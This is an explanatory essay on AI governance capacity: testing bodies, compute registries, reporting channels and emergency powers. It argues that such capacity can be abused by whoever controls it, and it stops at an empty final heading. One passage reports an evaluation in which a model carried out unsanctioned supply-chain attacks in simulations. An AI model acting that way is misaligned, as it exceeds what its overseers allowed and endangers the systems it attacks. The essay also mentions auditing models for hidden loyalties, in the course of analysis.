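# Why AI governance capacity that is useful in every scenario also empowers whoever controls it

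## What governance capacity is and how it is screened against scenarios

Governance capacity is the staff, information, legal powers and technical tools that an institution can use to oversee artificial intelligence (AI). A government has some of it if it employs people who can test AI models for dangerous abilities, knows which companies own the most AI chips, or has a law that lets an official block a model's release. Companies have it too. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, test and monitor their own systems and usually know far more about them than any regulator does.

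Many policy analysts want governments to build more AI governance capacity now, before anyone knows how AI will develop. They call some of it scenario-neutral because they expect it to be useful however AI technology and competition develop. But capacity with so many uses is also useful to almost anyone who controls it. Officials with a list of where AI chips are located can use it to enforce a safety limit. They or their successors can also use it to speed up an arms race, or to pressure a company whose owner has opposed them. People who study the problem disagree about how much weight to give that possibility, and about whether holding off on building the capacity would be any better.

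### Four instruments

Proposals for public capacity repeatedly include four instruments. One is a testing body, a public institution that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers give it access through voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the procedure. CAISI examines models before their public release, and developers frequently provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can see what a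 model can do when nothing makes it refuse. Staff from other agencies may take part. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

A compute registry records who holds large numbers of AI chips, where the chips are and sometimes how they are used. The idea relies on the fact that training the most capable models takes enormous quantities of specialised hardware, which is easier to count than software. The United States came close to having a registry under President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which told companies to report any very large computing cluster they acquired or possessed, along with its location and total computing power. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

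A reporting channel is a legal route for companies or employees to tell an authority about models, incidents or risks. California created one with SB 53, a law signed in September 2025. Large frontier developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks.

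An emergency power is legal authority to act fast, with fewer checks than usual, once an official declares that a condition is met. A standard American example is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president block or regulate a wide range of dealings with foreigners without a new vote in Congress after he declares a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad. Trump relied on the act in January 2021 to order identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies. Biden also relied on it in 2023 when he directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring those companies to report foreign customers who train large AI models.

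### Who holds the capacity in December 2026

CAISI is now officially named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with a September 2026 executive order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. Its duties, listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, go beyond safety testing. The centre evaluates models for cybersecurity, biological and chemical-weapons risks and compares American systems with those of adversaries. It also represents the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

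It does this without a permanent director and on $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) report carried by ABC News. The centre had also stopped publishing its assessments, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the AP anonymously that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could mute or alter the findings, while others expect the closer tie to bring the centre prominence and perhaps money.

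If the two former officials are right, the case shows that an organisation chart can mislead readers about who controls an institution. The controller is the person, office or coalition that decides how an institution uses its capacity at a given time. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, but its controller may be elsewhere. Outsiders can also find it hard to learn what rules the controller follows. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

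Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation, not a regulator, inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its job is to inform governments about advanced AI. Its strength comes from having more than 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models. In September 2026 it published an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did.

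The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has much stronger legal powers. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission when the computation used to train a general-purpose model passes a threshold, currently 10^25 operations, and must then assess the model's systemic risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate such models itself and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

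In the United States, the binding rules on frontier developers come mainly from two states, while several federal bills are pending in Congress. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish the safety framework they follow and to report incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires similar disclosure and sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Its requirements are due to take effect in January 2027. Both are transparency laws, and neither requires developers to get state approval before releasing a model.

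Washington has so far left the rest to the companies. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as the formal adoption of industry self-regulation. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers of control that the accord asks of each company. The company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor should check it again. An independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems found.

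The accord creates no new legal requirement. Trump called it morally binding, and by November his administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance, ABC News reported. The signatories and some of its sponsors read it differently. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", Basu writes, while the White House adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. The accord puts considerable governance capacity inside the firms, where a chief executive or board controls it.

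### Why analysts want measures that hold up across scenarios

Nobody knows how fast AI will advance, how hard it will be to make safe, or whether states will race each other or make agreements. Policymakers usually forecast first and then choose the best response to the forecast. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that this method does not work under such deep uncertainty, because either the parties cannot agree on a forecast and nothing happens, or they agree on one that turns out to be wrong and the plan fails.

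As an alternative, he describes Robust Decision Making, in which analysts run each candidate strategy through hundreds of plausible futures and look for the ones where it fails. They don't have to decide which future is most likely. A robustness screen is any procedure of this kind. It keeps the policy options that do acceptably well across many scenarios and drops the rest.

A small table can show a simplified version of the screen. The scores, out of ten, are illustrative, and a serious screen would use far more scenarios. The number in brackets is the option's regret, meaning how much worse it scores in a scenario than the best option for that scenario.

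| Option | Slow progress | Fast progress, AI hard to make safe | Fast progress, close race between states | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt frontier training | 2 (6) | 9 (0) | 1 (7) | 7 |
| Leave AI to existing law | 8 (0) | 1 (8) | 8 (0) | 8 |
| License every frontier model | 4 (4) | 7 (2) | 4 (4) | 4 |
| Build testing and reporting | 7 (1) | 6 (3) | 7 (1) | 3 |

If AI progress turns out to be slow, a halt (the top row) scores 2 and leaving things alone scores 8, so the halt's regret is 6. If AI comes fast and proves hard to make safe, the halt is the best choice and its regret is zero. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951 that a decision-maker who cannot assign probabilities should choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. With these numbers, that option is building testing and reporting (the bottom row), even though it is not the best option in any of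 the three futures. A looser screen that drops any option with a regret above 5 would also keep licensing.

The screen does not settle which option is best for people who are already confident about which future is coming. If someone gives the middle column a probability p and splits the rest equally between the other two, average scores favor the halt when p is above roughly 65%, leaving AI to existing law when p is below about 17%, and testing and reporting in between. The case for the bottom row therefore depends on doubt about which future is coming, as well as on the scores.

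Information and expertise tend to pass such screens because they impose little burden if the danger never arrives, whereas a halt or a licensing system imposes most of its burden immediately. They also help a government find out which scenario it is in. A testing body that sees models becoming dangerous gives officials grounds for switching to a stricter policy. The 6 in the middle column reflects the chance of such a switch, reduced for the time lost before anyone acts. If officials could not switch, the score should be much lower, because detecting the danger would not protect anyone.

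The Institute for Progress, an American policy organisation, has published a screen of this kind. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether governments should ever slow frontier development, and they look for preparations that make sense either way. They are particularly worried about AI that automates AI research and so speeds up its own improvement. They ask that a measure target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries. It should also be cheap or plainly beneficial even if automated AI research and its dangers prove unlikely, which is close to a regret test in words. The measures that pass include legal duties to report incidents and a CAISI with staff stationed inside the frontier developers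 and at least $84 million a year, more than eight times its present allocation.

### What the screen usually holds constant

The columns of such a table vary the technology and the rivals, but in every column the institution in the bottom row tests models honestly, protects what companies tell it in confidence and passes on what it finds. An analyst who gives it a 7 in any column has assumed a restrained controller, one who uses the capacity for its stated public purpose within the law. An abusive controller would use it for racing, surveillance, punishment or entrenchment (using power to make oneself hard to remove from power), and the accurate score might then be lower than the score for having built nothing.

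Fist and colleagues address this in their fifth criterion, which rules out a new regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused, and they acknowledge that government may regulate counterproductively. But their example of misuse is the concentration of power in a few companies, and they look to democratically accountable leaders for the legitimacy to manage the pace of AI. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud providers and government agencies would file their plans for specified crises in advance. The quality of a company's filing could affect its access to public computing resources or its eligibility for government contracts, which would give considerable leverage to whoever grades the filings. To limit regulatory capture, he would have an independent technical panel with rotating membership set the scenarios and the auditing standards. Both proposals address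 misuse in their initial design, but neither scores its measures again on the assumption that a hostile official is in charge.

Controllers usually change by ordinary means, such as an election or dismissal in government, or a boardroom vote or sale in a company. CAISI signed its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI under Biden and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk notes. A new administration is entitled to do that, and it isn't abusive. But it shows that staff, access and legal arrangements pass intact to people who had no part in creating them.

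Repurposing is the use of an institution or its data for an end other than the one it was created for. Mission creep is gradual repurposing, through small extensions that nobody decides on as a whole. The damage repurposing can do depends partly on the type of capacity. Symmetric capacity, such as a list of chip owners might provide, helps good and bad controllers about equally. Asymmetric capacity helps a restrained controller much more than an abusive one. A duty to publish test results is a plausible example, since an official who wants to hide something gains little from it.

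Judging what scenario-neutral capacity is worth if its holder changes, or was never trustworthy, requires a counterfactual baseline that describes what would happen, and who would hold power, if nobody built the capacity. Some actors would still have control in that baseline. In December 2026 they include six companies that have agreed to audit themselves, and these companies would keep their monitoring teams and their knowledge of unreleased models whether or not any government acquired its own.

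## What each instrument lets its controller do

The worry about scenario-neutral capacity is easier to assess as an argument with numbered steps.

1. A measure passes a robustness screen because it gives its holder a general ability to see what AI developers are doing, or to make them do something.
2. A general ability works whatever its user is trying to achieve.
3. So a measure that passes the screen also works for a user who wants to race, watch people, punish opponents or stay in power.

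The first step is roughly right. Low cost also helps a measure pass the screen, but a low-cost measure that let nobody see or do anything would score no better than leaving AI to existing law. The second step can fail because "general" has two meanings. A measure that passes is useful across technologies and levels of competition, but the conclusion requires an ability that is useful whatever the controller's aims. Symmetric capacity is like a master key, which works in any room of a building and is as useful to a burglar as to the caretaker. Asymmetric capacity is like a smoke alarm, which also works in any room but is almost useless to an arsonist.

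A weaker version of the argument still holds, which is that almost any measure that passes the screen gives an abusive controller something. The screen does not measure how much. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that much useful capacity is asymmetric, and whether that is right depends on what each instrument does.

### Knowledge, discretion and coercion

An instrument can give its controller knowledge that other people lack. It can give discretion over who receives something valuable, such as early access or a favourable rating. Or it can give the power to coerce people, either by making them obey or by physically stopping them.

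Knowing that a company owns a large data centre does not give an official the power to close it. Discretion over benefits gives the official more influence. The official still can't order the company to do anything, but a company that wants a benefit has a reason to please the official. If nobody has a legal right to the benefit, a company that is refused it will struggle to challenge the decision in court. Coercion works even on people who want nothing from the government.

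Writers on AI hardware use similar divisions. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) says a regulator could use control over computing for visibility, allocation (steering chips towards some users and away from others) and enforcement. These correspond roughly to knowledge, discretion and coercion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 proposed mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates their readiness. Monitoring based on cloud companies' existing records is ready now, while enforcement built into chips is among the least mature. Governments that regulate AI through hardware will therefore probably gain knowledge some years before they gain the means of coercion.

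### Testing bodies

A testing body mainly produces knowledge, which a restrained controller uses to get faults fixed before release. If a government attaches benefits or penalties to the results, the controller also gains discretion.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026, sets up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts American electronic espionage, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model up to 30 days before other outsiders get it, and can work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who receive it early. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, so officials cannot use it to stop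 a release, but they can influence which companies get the best defensive tools first.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, and that nobody has published criteria for becoming a trusted partner. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration declined to hand over key documents about the resulting framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. This secrecy would make favouritism hard to detect, but it is not evidence of favouritism.

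Racing is the easiest way to abuse a testing body. To find out whether a model can break into a power company's computers, testers have to get it to try, and the results are useful to anyone planning a similar attack. An attacker would also want the versions with weakened safeguards that developers provide to CAISI. A controller could pass the findings to the military without any new legal power. But the military can also buy models directly, so the testing body mostly gives it earlier notice and a better idea of what to ask for.

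Model testing could more plausibly help its controller stay in power than watch people, because test results describe models, not people. Evaluators who can measure how often a model helps with bioweapons can use much the same methods to measure how often it criticises the president, and their controller can then label the critical models unreliable. To turn that bad rating into censorship, the controller would also need power over releases, or a purchasing budget large enough that developers change their models to win contracts. A controller can also withhold a bad result about a friendly company's model. If the public assumes the model passed, people may trust it more than they would have without any testing.

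Skill in testing AI models can also be used against someone misusing AI. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* recommends auditing models for secret loyalties, meaning hidden training that would make a widely used model serve one person or a small group. It also recommends building technical capacity in the legislature as well as the executive. If Congress had its own testers, a president planning to misuse AI would not control the only competent ones in the government.

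### Compute registries

Sastry and colleagues describe a possible international registry to which producers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer of AI chips. Auditors would check it for missing chips, and each chip might carry a physical identifier. A safety regulator could use the registry to find clusters large enough to train a dangerous model, and states could use it to check each other's promises. Sastry and colleagues draw a comparison with the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when mistaken estimates of Soviet missile numbers put pressure on the United States to build more. A good count of AI chips could calm similar fears, though they grant that more openness could speed up a race in some cases.

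A government can also use the same ledger to decide which rivals to cut off, and most current American work on tracking chips has that purpose. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. In March 2026 a House committee approved a bill that would make the Commerce Department require chipmakers to do more to prevent such smuggling (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). A Commerce Department rule that took effect in November requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing to companies based in China. The rule also adds licensing for five other countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, but exempts some sales to American-headquartered buyers there if the exporter reports them (Morrison Foerster,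 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The licensing files and exporters' reports will form a partial record of who holds advanced chips abroad. These measures serve their stated aim of competition with China, but a safety regulator would want much the same record.

A government racing to develop AI might also count everyone's chips except its own. *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, a forum essay, draws this lesson from the history of nuclear technology, in which governments strictly regulated civilian use while competing to build weapons. Military data centres would be obvious candidates for exemption from any chip registry.

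A list of chip owners is of limited use for surveillance because most AI developers rent their chips, so the listed owner is often a large cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft. Watching the users requires the cloud companies' customer records, which already exist. Ansari notes that providers record the type of hardware, the hours of use and the power drawn, and that software trained on such signals has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy when nobody was trying to hide it. Identity checks on customers would add the names of the people behind a company and the purpose they gave. An official who combined all this with the registry could list the people and projects using the chips as well as the buildings that house them.

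A registry limited to large clusters of high-end data-centre AI chips would list few dissidents at first. These chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, according to O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. The registry would expose a company whose owner has opposed the government, or perhaps a rich university, long before it exposed someone running an opposition newsletter from a laptop. But its coverage may spread without anyone deciding to extend it. Ansari reports that the computation used to train the most advanced models has doubled about every six months. If that continued, a fixed threshold that catches only the largest training run today would, in three years, catch runs a sixty-fourth the size of the largest at that time.

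Supporters of governing AI through hardware warned early that it could be misused. In 2024, while Biden's order on reporting large clusters was still in force, Sastry and colleagues asked about a chip registry: "How could corrupt or oppressive policymakers misuse this information?" They wanted an answer before any government built such a registry. They called compute governance a "double-edged sword" that could damage civil liberties and help authoritarian governments hold on to power, and they advised excluding small-scale computing from it. Trump's revocation of the order removed the immediate need to answer their question, but the tracking measures of 2026 make it relevant again.

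Some proposals go beyond a list and put controls in the chips. Under what O'Gara and colleagues call offline licensing, a chip would work only while it held a valid cryptographic licence. They favour research on such tools because nobody can foresee which policies will be needed, and the tools would give governments options. The robustness screen rests on the same reasoning, but here it supports a tool that would give its controller the power to coerce. They also warn that careless designs could increase government surveillance and suppress legitimate activity. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that monitoring hardware inside chips would be at least a government-mandated security hole, and at worst a backdoor through which officials could watch all the AI computing done on them. This is a strong objection to monitoring hardware,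 but it doesn't apply to a list of owners, which gives nobody access to the owners' machines. Ansari cites an estimate that chips that meter their own use would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to deploy widely.

### Reporting channels

A reporting channel also gives its controller information that somebody would usually have preferred to keep private. A restrained controller uses the channel to learn about a dangerous model in time to warn the public, or other developers whose systems may have the same fault.

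What an abuser gains depends mostly on who sees the reports. Winter and Bullock distinguish transparency requirements, which make companies publish information, from reporting requirements, which make them tell an agency. They want both, because an agency can receive details that would be dangerous or commercially damaging to publish. Those confidential details are also the ones worth misusing, since a controller can't hoard or sell information that is already public.

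Sastry and colleagues point out that an agency collecting reports on large training runs would know a great deal about the state of frontier AI, and that its files would attract commercial and government spies. Even one employee who left the agency for a competitor could take valuable information with them. Whoever controls the agency can also deliberately pass such information to a company they favour, and a single conversation may be enough. A state that wants to race can give one developer's reports to its own laboratories. Neither abuse requires coercion, because disclosing a trade secret is enough to harm its owner.

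Incident reports also give officials leverage over companies. Every large developer is likely to have incidents, and an official with all the files can choose whose to publicise and when. Even without the power to fine a company, that official could embarrass it before a share sale.

Whistleblower law protects employees from their employer, but it may do little against a controller who gives a friendly company the names of employees who report it. The controller could also encourage staff at an unfriendly company to inform on its owners. It is also easy to change what a reporting channel covers. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports to the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). The bill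 is not abusive, but a legislature could use nearly the same words to set up a channel for reporting unsafe models, and a later legislature could change the list of reportable wrongs.

### Emergency powers

An emergency power lets its holder coerce others directly. If criminals are using a model to attack hospitals, an official who can order its developer to switch it off within the hour may save lives, whereas ordinary rule-making would take months.

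The same order would work against a harmless model that journalists use to investigate the government. An official with broad emergency authority could make companies put military work ahead of other customers, or make cloud providers hand over customer data. They could cut a disfavoured company off from its suppliers or, a week before an election, switch off the tools an opposition party relies on. Each power's scope depends on its statute. The 1977 act described earlier covers dealings with foreigners and would not support all of these actions. Within its scope, though, an abuser needs only to declare that the condition is met. A court may overturn the declaration, but not until after the election.

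Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency authority out of their recommendations because it is hard to write a law that permits its use in a real emergency but forbids its abuse. They see the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic as a case of abuse, but note that the government might want to take the same actions in a real emergency.

In practice, an order needs people to carry it out. Lawyers have to draft it, agents have to deliver it, and technicians have to turn off the machines. Any of them can refuse or delay.

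### A ranking from asymmetric to symmetric

The table splits reporting in two, because publication changes its character so much. The order is a judgement based on the arguments above.

| Instrument, from most asymmetric to most symmetric | Produces | Reason for its place | What an abuser would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish reports | Knowledge that everyone shares | The controller cannot hoard it, and the public can act on it | Power to suppress or falsify reports |
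| Testing body with no say over release | Knowledge about models, some discretion | Results concern dangers more than people, but help with racing | A military user, or power over releases or purchasing |
| Confidential reporting channel | Knowledge about companies and employees | Reports begin with a danger, but contain secrets worth passing on | Nothing for a leak; enforcement powers for punishment |
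| Registry of large computing clusters | Knowledge about assets and owners | An address is about as useful for one aim as for another | Customer records to watch users; legal power to close sites |
| Emergency power | Coercion | One order can stop a hazard or an opponent | A declaration, and people to carry it out |

The ranking compares how evenly each instrument serves good and bad controllers, not how much harm it can do. A registry serves them more evenly than a confidential reporting channel does, but an abuser who controlled only one of the two could probably do more damage with the reports. A reader who fears an arms race most also has reason to move the testing body down the ranking, because findings about cyberattacks are nearly as useful for attack as for defense.

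Small changes in the law can greatly change where an instrument ranks. If developers need a testing body's approval before they release a model, the body belongs near the bottom, because officials can refuse approval for any reason they can disguise. A registry tied to chips that stop working without a licence also belongs there.

### How the instruments combine

Governments hold several of these instruments at once, and some combinations are more dangerous than the ranking suggests. Suppose officials have an emergency power to shut down AI computing but no record of where that computing takes place, and they want to use the power against a company they dislike. They could order the whole industry to stop, but that would also disrupt hospitals, banks and their own supporters. They could close the sites they know about, but the company could move its work elsewhere. With a registry, they could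 shut down only that company's data centres.

A targeted shutdown requires both the registry and the emergency power. The registry makes the power easier to abuse, because the controller can spare bystanders who might otherwise have objected. It also makes it easier for a restrained controller to stop one dangerous model, so the two together are about as symmetric as the emergency power alone, and much easier to use. Remote controls in the chips would make a targeted shutdown easier still. O'Gara and colleagues mention deactivating smuggled chips once a location check finds them in a prohibited country. A controller with that ability could shut down chips without visiting the data centre, where a technician might have refused to help.

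A testing body can support or check an emergency power, depending on who controls it. A controller who runs both can press the testers to produce a finding against any model the controller wants to stop. If the testers answer to someone else, they can publish a contrary result and make an emergency declaration harder to defend in court.

Legislatures can easily overlook such combinations because they pass the parts at different times, and each bill may look harmless on its own. In the United States the 1977 act is already in force, so anyone proposing a registry should judge it as an addition to that act. Because the act concerns foreign dealings, the registry would add more to the president's power over foreign-owned clusters than over purely domestic ones.

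The case for safety also relies on combining instruments. The earlier screen scored testing and reporting on the assumption that officials could switch to a stricter policy, which requires someone to hold coercive power. A registry would be fairly safe from abuse if nobody had the power to act on its records, but it would not be very useful. An analyst who counts the benefits of the combination therefore has to count its dangers too.

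### The bad principal problem

Alignment raises a similar problem, which *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) calls the bad principal problem. The principal is the person or organisation that the AI system is aligned with and acts for, usually its developer. If the principal means to do harm, better alignment makes things worse, because the system becomes more helpful to the principal and also safer for the principal to use, since it is less likely to cause an accident. The paper's example is a totalitarian government that uses AI aligned with it for mass surveillance or to entrench itself.

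Better alignment with the company that controls a chatbot can help prevent misuse by customers, though not by the company itself. If the company doesn't want the chatbot to help with bioweapons, better alignment makes the chatbot more likely to refuse a user who asks.

Governance capacity fits the same pattern, with the institution in place of the AI system and the controller in place of the principal. A competent, obedient testing body is useful to whoever directs it. The same exception applies when a body faithfully follows its statute. It can then refuse an official who wants something else, much as the chatbot refuses the user, provided the official cannot replace its staff.

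Both problems arise together when governments use AI for administrative work. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that as AI replaces human officials, nobody will be left to refuse unlawful orders or to stall. An emergency order would then no longer need people's cooperation, its last practical requirement, even if the law had not changed.

Guest and colleagues suggest several remedies. Governments could license the development of powerful AI and deny licences to likely wrongdoers, or control access to very large computing clusters. Developers could guard their models better against theft. Licensing and computing controls would help against a criminal group, but they depend on the government being restrained. If the government is the bad principal, they give it more of the instruments described here. Guest and colleagues acknowledge that restricting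 access to computing might concentrate power. *The Alignment Trap*, a forum essay, suggests keeping some alignment research private, on the grounds that methods for controlling AI also serve people who would misuse it. Much of that research happens inside frontier developers, so secrecy would leave it in the hands of their executives, who could be bad principals too.

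## The case for building capacity before the scenario is known

A government that waits until it knows what AI requires may not have enough time left to do it well. Because of this risk, Winter and Bullock argue for a strategy they call radical optionality, in which governments hold back from heavy regulation for now but spend very freely on building the ability to regulate competently later.

The case starts from four assumptions. There is a real possibility that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, will arrive within ten years. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to get the benefits while limiting the risks. A technology with major military uses will eventually need some government oversight. The institutions that could provide it take years to build.

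Winter and Bullock do not try to prove that transformative AI is coming, so a reader who is sure it isn't has little reason to accept their argument. Bullock (2026), a shorter version of the argument, assumes only some chance that it will arrive within about 15 years. Winter and Bullock compare nuclear power with nuclear weapons to show that oversight is unavoidable. Governments may well have overregulated power stations, but hardly anyone wants private buyers to be free to acquire warheads.

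### Lead times, and the cost of being late

Winter and Bullock think governments can't wait to see which scenario arrives, because they can't build institutions quickly. A government has to recruit scarce experts, set up secure ways of testing models and sharing the results, and pass laws that leave officials room to respond to surprises. Meanwhile, AI improves roughly exponentially, and institutions are bad at anticipating exponential growth. For example, the International Energy Agency underestimated solar power for more than a decade, repeatedly forecasting that growth would level off while the industry kept growing by about 25% a year.

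By contrast, *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that the American government could already make companies slow frontier development with almost no preparation. This is compatible with the view that governments need years to prepare if officials can order a broad slowdown quickly but need those years to learn how to target specific companies or facilities. That would be mildly reassuring about misuse, because preparation would be less useful to an official who doesn't care whom an order hurts. It would still help someone who wanted to abuse the power against a particular target, such as a single company's data centres.

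Building capacity late also carries a political risk. Fist and Khan, in *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, expect that if serious risks appear, the public will demand action and politicians may respond with ill-considered or even draconian measures. Their example is a proposed ban on AI data centres, which would slow AI research but also deny computing power to people working on other problems. If they are right, a country that declines to build governance capacity may, after a shock, get harsh rules written by people who know little about AI.

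### What Winter and Bullock would build

Most of their measures produce information. Besides public and confidential reporting, they want auditors to check later that companies keep to their own plans. Reporting need not be burdensome. They estimate that a rule the Biden administration proposed but never finished would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. Their measures would also let employees warn the government of a serious danger even if their employer had broken no law.

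Congress would give CAISI a permanent legal basis, more money and a wider mandate. The government would also write security standards to prevent the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and could make those standards a condition of federal contracts. Winter and Bullock also favour private regulators supervised by a competent public office. They oppose any broad federal ban on state AI laws before federal rules exist to replace them.

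They consider hiring the most important item. Governments should employ more experts than they currently need and might keep a reserve of people from industry to call on in an emergency. In the podcast *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026) discuss the danger that Europe's more precautionary approach produces rules before anyone has the expertise to enforce them.

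### Why an option cannot hurt its holder

An option is a right to do something without a duty to do it. It is valuable because its holder can wait for information before deciding. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a town's old bridge has become unsafe. If it is unsafe and stays open, the town will lose 100. Closing it costs 20 in lost trade, whether or not it is safe.

If nobody has the power to close the bridge, the town's expected loss is 10, a tenth of 100. Closing it as a precaution would be worse, because the town would lose 20 for certain. Now suppose the town spends 1 on an inspection and gives the mayor the right to close the bridge. If the inspector finds it unsafe, the mayor closes it, and the town loses 20 instead of 100. Otherwise the mayor leaves it open. The expected loss is now 2, plus 1 for the inspection, so the town is better off by 7.

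The right to close the bridge cannot make the mayor worse off, because the mayor doesn't have to use it. It is also worth more when people know less about whether the bridge is safe. If everyone were certain that it was safe, neither the inspection nor the right to close it would be worth anything. Deep uncertainty about AI, which makes most policies harder to defend, therefore strengthens the case for radical optionality.

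Even the claim that capacity benefits its holder needs some care. A mayor can misread a good inspection report and close a safe bridge. The power to close bridges also gives ferry owners a reason to lobby the mayor. An AI company would have a similar reason to lobby an agency that could block a rival's models, whether the rival was dangerous or merely successful.

The larger gap in the argument concerns everyone other than the mayor. Suppose the mayor has a grudge against the district across the river, which voted for an opponent, and closes the bridge whatever the inspector finds. The mayor values the right as much as before. But the town now loses a certain 20, plus 1 wasted on the inspection, for a total of 21. If nobody had held the power, its expected loss would have been 10. With these numbers, the town should grant the right only if it puts the chance of getting such a mayor below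 about 39%.

So the public can conclude that more options are better only if it also assumes that whoever holds them will usually use them for the public's benefit. Winter and Bullock write about giving options to "democratic governments", and their argument relies heavily on the word "democratic". An elected government is more likely than a dictatorship to meet this assumption, but the mayor with the grudge was also elected.

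In *The Origins of State Capacity*, Besley and Persson (2009) model governments that choose how much to invest in their ability to tax and to enforce the law. In their model, political stability and inclusive institutions encourage that investment, partly because a government has little to gain from building capacity that it expects its rivals to inherit and use against its supporters. A party that expects to lose the next election could therefore oppose a powerful AI agency even if it believes AI is dangerous.

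### When 95% of the money may be wasted

Winter and Bullock argue that governments should hardly worry about the financial cost of these measures. Even if a measure has a 95% chance of achieving nothing, they write, the other 5% chance would justify the money a thousand times over.

Fist and colleagues want $84 million a year for CAISI. With a 5% chance of success, a year's funding breaks even if success is worth 20 times as much, or about $1.7 billion. For a thousandfold return, success would have to be worth about $1.7 trillion, roughly 5% of what the American economy produces in a year. Neither figure is absurd for a change as large as the industrial revolution, provided that one well-funded agency could make that much difference to how the change goes.

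But the calculation assumes that a failed measure only wastes money, when it could also be misused, which is worse. Suppose a measure has a 5% chance of producing a large benefit, a 1% chance of helping someone entrench themselves in power, and otherwise does nothing. Ignoring its cost, the measure is worth having only if the harm from entrenchment is less than five times the benefit. More transformative AI would increase both the benefit and what a ruler could do with control over the technology, so stressing AI's importance does not strengthen the case for the measure.

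Winter and Bullock themselves use similar reasoning against the precautionary principle, which says governments should forbid a risky activity until it is proven safe. Some of its defenders say that even a tiny chance of human extinction outweighs any ordinary benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that the possible benefits of AI may be just as unlimited, since it might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. A sceptic about governance capacity can answer the 95% argument in the same way. Winter and Bullock tell governments to be wary of counterproductive measures, so they don't mean the argument to excuse a measure that is likely to backfire. But somebody still has to estimate how likely a measure is to backfire, however large the stakes are.

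### How they answer the objection about misuse

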